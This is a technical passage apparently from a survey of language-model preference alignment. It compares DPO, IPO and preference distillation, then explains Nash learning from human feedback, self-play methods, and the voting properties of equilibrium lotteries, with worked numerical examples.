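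The curvature condition favours IPO's squared loss, which has the same curvature everywhere. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 when the scaled lead βv is zero but only 0.00005 when it is 10, so large errors in the lead barely change the loss. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation experiment, IPO did outperform DPO, and removing π_ref from the loss made results slightly but consistently worse. *Beyond RLHF* reported better results on TL;DR after removing π_ref from DPO's loss, but it also added a separate KL penalty.

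### Narrowing the gap in 2026

If the reward model provides most of the advantage, an offline method could use one without generating new responses. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) first tested this premise on HH-RLHF by comparing offline DPO with iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples responses, ranks them with a preference model and trains on the results. The preference model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model.

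Iterative DPO did better at both model sizes. The separate preference model also estimated the true preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implied reward did, and judged newly generated responses more accurately. However, the true preferences came from another reward model of the same general form, which may have made them easier for the preference model to learn.

DP3O trains a preference model on the fixed dataset and uses its probabilities to soften the recorded labels. Suppose the recorded label says that A beat B, and the preference model gives A an 80% chance. An equal mixture of the two sets the target at 90%. The best-fitting reward gap is then log 9, or about 2.2, whereas the recorded label alone would push it to infinity. On chat and other benchmarks, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train. This suggests that much of the gain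 does not require sampling from the current policy, although the preference model may come from a different language model and bring in knowledge that the policy lacks.

Online training can also do worse than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, an offline version of DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and kept that gain. An online version using the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to online training repeatedly exploiting the reward model's biases, while offline training uses its scores only once, to build the dataset. It links the problem to the reward model being external to the policy. Swamy and colleagues found the opposite, also with a separate reward model, but theirs started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learned from comparisons for the same task.

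New preference labels on the policy's own responses, by contrast, add evidence. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that any learner restricted to samples from the starting policy needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² in the worst case, where ε is the permitted error and C measures coverage. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many comparisons. With on-policy training, coverage improves as the policy does, so later comparisons are more informative than earlier ones.

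## Replacing the reward with a game between policies

When pooled preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can represent them, but two policies can still be compared by which one people prefer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) base a training method on this comparison in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first fit a preference model, which takes the prompt and both responses and predicts p(y ≻ y') without scoring either response separately. They then search for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

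### Why such a policy exists

Let P(π ≻ π') be the probability that annotators prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π'. In the game, the first player chooses π and the second chooses π'. The first player receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives the remainder, P(π' ≻ π). Let v be the highest win rate a player can guarantee when they choose first and the opponent picks the best reply.

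Both players have the same options, so if the second player chooses first, that player can also guarantee v, which leaves the first player with 1 − v. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, with finitely many responses, choosing first is no disadvantage in such a game. So v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

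Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. Let a policy write the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. Against this policy, each response's win rate exceeds one half by

- 0.1b − 0.3c for A,
- 0.2c − 0.1a for B,
- 0.3a − 0.2b for C.

All three amounts are zero when a = 2c and b = 3c. The equilibrium policy therefore outputs A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Every response, and every mixture of responses, wins exactly half the time against it.

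### What a fitted score would choose

A fitted Bradley-Terry score ranks responses by their average win rate against μ. If μ produces A, B and C equally often, the average win rates are 43%, 53% and 53%, so B and C tie for first. At other sampling frequencies, C comes first if A makes up more than a third of the samples and B less than half. B comes first if A makes up less than a third and C more than a sixth, and A comes first if B makes up more than half and C less than a sixth. Whichever response a reward-maximising policy chooses, another response beats it by a clear majority. The three average win rates are equal only when μ is the equilibrium policy.

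Munos and colleagues also define a version of the game with a KL penalty. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π'‖π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β).

The formula is the same as for IPO's optimum, except that the opponent is π* instead of a fixed μ. The table compares the methods at β = 0.1, with μ and π_ref both uniform. The last column gives each policy's win rate against the opponent that does best against it.

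| Policy | A | B | C | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 46.7% |
| DPO | 1% | 50% | 50% | 40.2% |
| IPO | 16% | 42% | 42% | 43.1% |
| Equilibrium with KL penalty | 24% | 48% | 28% | 46.9% |
| Equilibrium without penalty | 33% | 50% | 17% | 50% |

DPO and IPO both produce policies that are easier to beat than the untrained reference policy, because they give C more weight than the equilibrium does, and B beats C.

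The two targets can also differ when scores fit the preferences perfectly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, B beats A 90% of the time, C beats A 67% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. Scores of 0 for A, log 9 for B and log 2 for C reproduce these rates. Suppose the policy must produce A twice as often as B. Producing A two thirds of the time and B one third gives an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always producing C, but annotators prefer C to that mixture 50.5% of the time.

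Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of opinion better than a reward does. They imagine three types of annotator, each with only one firm preference. The first type prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of annotators, a policy that maximises the fitted reward always writes A. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, it always writes B. The equilibrium policy changes much less. It writes A, B and C 34%, 34% and 32% of the time in the first case, and 33%, 33% and 34% of the time in the second.

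This stability depends on preferences forming a cycle. With only two responses and no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always produces A if 51% of annotators prefer A, and always produces B if only 49% do. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium for two responses is the same as IPO's optimum. The game therefore preserves variety when majority preferences form a cycle, but not when a majority outvotes a minority.

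### Models that can represent cycles

The simplest preference model is a language model that takes both responses as input. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair among 32 responses takes 496 evaluations, while a reward model needs 32. Its output can also change with the order of the two responses. Unlike a fitted score, the ideal preference model does not depend on μ, because p(y ≻ y') depends only on the two responses being compared. With limited data, however, a trained model's accuracy still depends on which pairs annotators compared.

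Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid the cost of comparing pairs by giving each response a list of numbers, or vector. In the smallest version, the vectors are v = (v₁, v₂) for y and w = (w₁, w₂) for y', and the log-odds that y beats y' are

v₁·w₂ − v₂·w₁.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, so the predicted preference doesn't depend on their order. If the second number is always 1, the formula reduces to v₁ − w₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Letting both numbers vary allows cyclic preferences. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.41) for B and (−2.09, −1.39) for C reproduce the win rates of 60%, 70% and 80% almost exactly.

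Larger versions sum the same expression over several pairs of numbers, called planes. A separate part of the network weights each plane according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough planes can represent any preferences among a finite set of responses. A single plane cannot represent a response that beats all three members of a cycle, because their vectors would have to lie on the same side of a line, where the formula always ranks them in a consistent order. Two planes can represent such a case, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows that any fixed number of planes will fail to represent some cases in which one response beats every member of a cycle.

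Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cyclic preferences they had constructed. It was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing, which confirms that their model can learn cycles when they exist. Their model also consistently outperformed Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. This result is more relevant to practice, but it could come from the model's more flexible architecture rather than from cycles in people's preferences.

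### Nash-MD

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a form of mirror descent, which improves a distribution by repeatedly multiplying its probabilities. Each round first mixes the current policy π_t with the reference policy:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ)·π_ref(y)^(ηβ).

It then raises the probability of responses that do well against this mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ m_t)).

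The step size η shrinks each round. With the step sizes Munos and colleagues recommend, η is 1/β in the first round, so m_t equals π_ref and the result is IPO's optimum for μ = π_ref. In the example at β = 0.1, the first round gives 16%, 42% and 42%. The second gives 15%, 48% and 36%, and later rounds approach an equilibrium of 24%, 48% and 28%.

After T rounds, the divergence KL(π*‖π_T) is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The equilibrium policy never loses the regularised game, so each round shrinks the divergence by a fraction ηβ, apart from an error of at most 2η². At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 only after about 8,000 rounds. It assumes that the preferences are known exactly and that every response's probability can be adjusted freely.

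The guarantee applies to the last policy. Many older methods for solving games keep circling the equilibrium, and only the average of all their past policies converges. With language models, averaging requires keeping many copies of the model, which takes a lot of storage.

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with sampling. The current policy writes y, the mixture writes y', and the preference model compares them. Training then changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

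P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Sampling exactly from the mixture would require summing over all possible texts, which is intractable (*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, 2025). Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' predictions one token at a time. This gives a different distribution over whole texts, and the theorem does not apply to it.

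The preference model can be trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. The new responses then add no evidence about people's preferences, as in two-stage RLHF.

### Self-play with one policy

Training each new policy to beat the previous one does not guarantee progress, because policies can beat each other in a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with nine responses, numbered 1 to 9, in which the higher number always wins. One policy writes 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and a third with 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each 5/9 of the time, even though everyone agrees on the order of the responses.

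Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that self-play can still find the equilibrium if the policy changes gradually. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), repeats three steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A person or a preference model compares them, and each response's win rate against the others becomes its reward.
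3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with these rewards, after which the policy writes new responses.

Game-solving methods usually train two policies against each other, but one is enough here because the game is symmetric. If both players start with the same policy and use the same update rule, they get the same win rates, so their policies remain identical. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over all rounds approaches the equilibrium. If one policy beats all others by a clear margin, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of the usual 1/√T.

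In a test with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a learned reward usually chose a single option. In simulated control tasks where a true reward determined the preferences, SPO learned at least as efficiently as the reward-based method. But when Swamy and colleagues flipped some preference labels at random, the reward-based method did noticeably better than SPO on some tasks, probably because fitting a reward model averages out noise. They did not test SPO on language models or fixed datasets. With language models, SPO would need at least two responses per prompt to compute a reward, while a reward model can score a single response.

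### Online IPO is self-play

IPO's optimum is the best reply to a fixed opponent, μ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces μ with the current policy. At each step the policy generates two responses, a preference model compares them, and training applies the IPO loss to the pair. The gradient omits the policy's effect on which responses are sampled.

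Training can stop only at a policy that is IPO's optimum when μ is the policy itself. This requires

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

which is the condition for the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game. Calandriello and colleagues also show that the average update points in the same direction as self-play. An offline loss that Azar and colleagues derived without any game theory thus becomes a method for solving the game once the data come from the current policy.

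DPO does not have this property. With two responses, online DPO and online IPO have the same target only if annotators are evenly split. Online DPO still fits log-odds, even with new samples.

Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which applies the IPO loss to responses from a Nash-MD mixture of the current and reference policies. With a constant mixture weight, it has the same fixed point as Nash-MD. IPO-MD's updates may be less noisy because they use both responses in a pair, whereas Nash-MD's change the probability of only one.

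### Tests on language models

Munos et al. and Calandriello et al. tested these methods on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. In the tests by Munos et al., Nash-MD with a mixture weight of 1/8 on the reference policy won 59.8% of comparisons with RLHF, 59.2% with plain self-play, and 83.7% with a policy trained only to beat the fixed reference policy. This last policy also lost to RLHF 85% of the time, so training against a changing opponent mattered much more than the exact mixture weight.

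Calandriello and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model with several online methods. The table gives online IPO's win rate against each of the others. One of these, Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), replaces DPO's logistic loss with one that stops falling once the preferred response's lead over the rejected one is large enough.

| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% |
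| Online DPO | 60.8% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 79.1% |

The lead over IPO-MD is within the margin of error. The lead over reinforcement learning is hard to interpret, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the best version of every other method by its win rate against one fixed reinforcement learning policy. They had selected that policy after only 10,000 training steps, while the other methods could train for 30,000.

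The two papers also report conflicting results on self-play. Nash-MD beat self-play in the first paper, but in the second it lost to online IPO, whose average update is the same as self-play's. Munos and colleagues suggest that tuning may explain such differences, since they used the same settings for every game-based method, whereas Calandriello and colleagues tuned each one separately. Munos and colleagues also say their experiments do not show that the game is better than RLHF, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

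Neither test checked the theoretical guarantee that no policy can beat the trained one. Checking it would require training new opponents specifically to defeat the trained policy. Winning against a handful of other methods is weaker evidence, and a policy that maximises a good reward could do the same.

Later work keeps the game but changes the training. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang and colleagues combine their vector model with repeated rounds of self-play. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* builds a new preference dataset in each round, keeps only pairs with a large margin and minimises a loss on them directly. It uses an optimistic form of mirror descent, which Swamy and colleagues recommend when the last policy, and not just the average, has to converge.

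### Opponents missing from the data

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pessimistic method such as χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can offer the same guarantee for general preferences. Their proof uses two populations that differ only in their preferences. In both, π_ref covers an equilibrium policy well, since that policy makes no response more than twice as likely as π_ref does. Even though the learner knows that the true population is one of these two, for any method and any number of comparisons, the best opponent in at least one of them beats the trained policy at least 53.1% of the time on average.

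For example, suppose π_ref writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and that there are two possible populations of annotators, both evenly split between A and B. In the first, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so always writing A is an equilibrium policy. In the second, B beats C 75% of the time and C always beats A, so always writing B is an equilibrium policy. Both policies have a coverage coefficient of only 2.

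The data contain only comparisons of A with B, which look the same in both populations. If the method chooses A and the data came from the second population, C beats it every time. The best hedge is to write all three responses equally often, but in each population some opponent still beats this mixture 58% of the time.

Pessimism cannot solve this problem. When responses have true rewards, A's reward is the same however good C is, so a pessimistic method can choose A even if C might be better. In the game, A's quality depends on its opponents, including those that never appear in the data. The data therefore have to cover both the equilibrium policy and the policies that could beat the trained one.

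Huang and colleagues give a sufficient condition: some policy close to π_ref must do nearly as well against the trained policy as the best opponent does. The data therefore needs to cover a near-best reply to the trained policy, but not every policy. The condition fails in the example because the best reply to B in the first population is C, which no policy near π_ref produces.

The method for this setting is an iterative version of χPO. It first fits a preference model to the fixed dataset by least squares. In each round, the current policy generates an opponent's response, the preference model compares other responses with it, and a regression turns the results into the next policy. Each round uses the same mixed penalty as χPO. The final output is a policy chosen at random from all rounds.

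For any coverage limit C ≥ 1, the bound on the policy's disadvantage has two parts. The first is the gap in strength between the best opponent overall and the best one whose χ²-divergence from π_ref is at most C. The second is a statistical error that is proportional to C and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and of unlabelled samples. A larger C admits more opponents, which can reduce the gap, but it increases the statistical error.

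The KL-regularised game has a weaker goal. It penalises an opponent by β times its divergence from π_ref, and this penalty is infinite for an opponent that writes C. The equilibrium policy therefore no longer has to do well against C, but it also has no guarantee of doing well if people prefer C.

### Voting properties

In voting theory, the equilibrium for a single prompt without a KL penalty is a maximal lottery, a rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965. Halpern and colleagues note that if one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the earlier example where A narrowly beats both B and C, the lottery chooses A, while a fitted score can favour B.

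Duplicating an option also leaves the lottery's probabilities for the other options unchanged. In the 60/70/80 example, adding a duplicate of C leaves A at 1/3 and B at 1/2, and the two copies of C share the remaining 1/6. With equal sampling, the fitted scores of B and C are tied, but the duplicate of C would put B ahead, and a duplicate of A would put C ahead.

But Halpern and colleagues report that adding a near-copy of a response can change the lottery, no matter how closely it resembles the original. Suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time, so the lottery always chooses A. If we then add a paraphrase of A that beats A 50.1% of the time but loses to B 50.1% of the time, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from 0 to 1/3. This is a serious weakness because paraphrases are far more common than exact copies in generated text. A KL penalty reduces the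 effect, since at β = 0.1 a margin of 0.1 percentage points changes the odds between two responses by only about 1%. But it also prevents a majority winner from receiving all the probability.

Merging populations does not cause this problem. If a policy is an equilibrium for each of two groups, it is also an equilibrium for the combined group, because its pooled win rate against any opponent is an average of two rates that are each at least half. Swamy and colleagues point out that this matters when developers combine datasets. They also note that no rule that always picks a single response has all of the lottery's consistency properties. In the worst case, the lottery also loses less average welfare than a fitted reward does.

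### Whether anyone wants a lottery

The equilibrium's guarantee holds on average over the responses the policy might write, not for each one. In the 60/70/80 example, a majority would prefer a different response whatever the policy writes, since 80% of people prefer C to A, 60% prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to C. Someone who asks a question once gets only one response, and a sixth of the time it is C.

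The equilibrium policy can also write a response less often after it becomes more popular, because each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. If C's win rate against A rose from 80% to 90%, the policy would write A 29% of the time, B 57% and C 14%, which is a smaller share for C than before. This makes sense as a defence against an opposing policy, since B is safer to write when A is weaker, but it is harder to justify as a way of representing what people want.

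One reply is that pooled preferences can cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, as Munos and colleagues point out. The cycle may therefore reflect a real conflict between people rather than confused annotators. In the earlier example of three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, any single choice would leave two thirds of annotators preferring one particular alternative. Swamy and colleagues defend a lottery on the grounds that, over many conversations, it at least avoids disappointing the same people every time.

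The lottery also depends on which responses are available. If the policy can write a compromise that a majority prefers to each of A, B and C, the equilibrium policy always produces that compromise.

But if every individual is consistent, the conflict exists only because one policy has to serve them all. With the same three groups, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, so everyone gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite equally often. A policy that knew which group a user belonged to could always give them their favourite. Cycles in pooled preferences are therefore a good reason to stop representing preferences with a single score, but a weaker reason to answer an individual at random.
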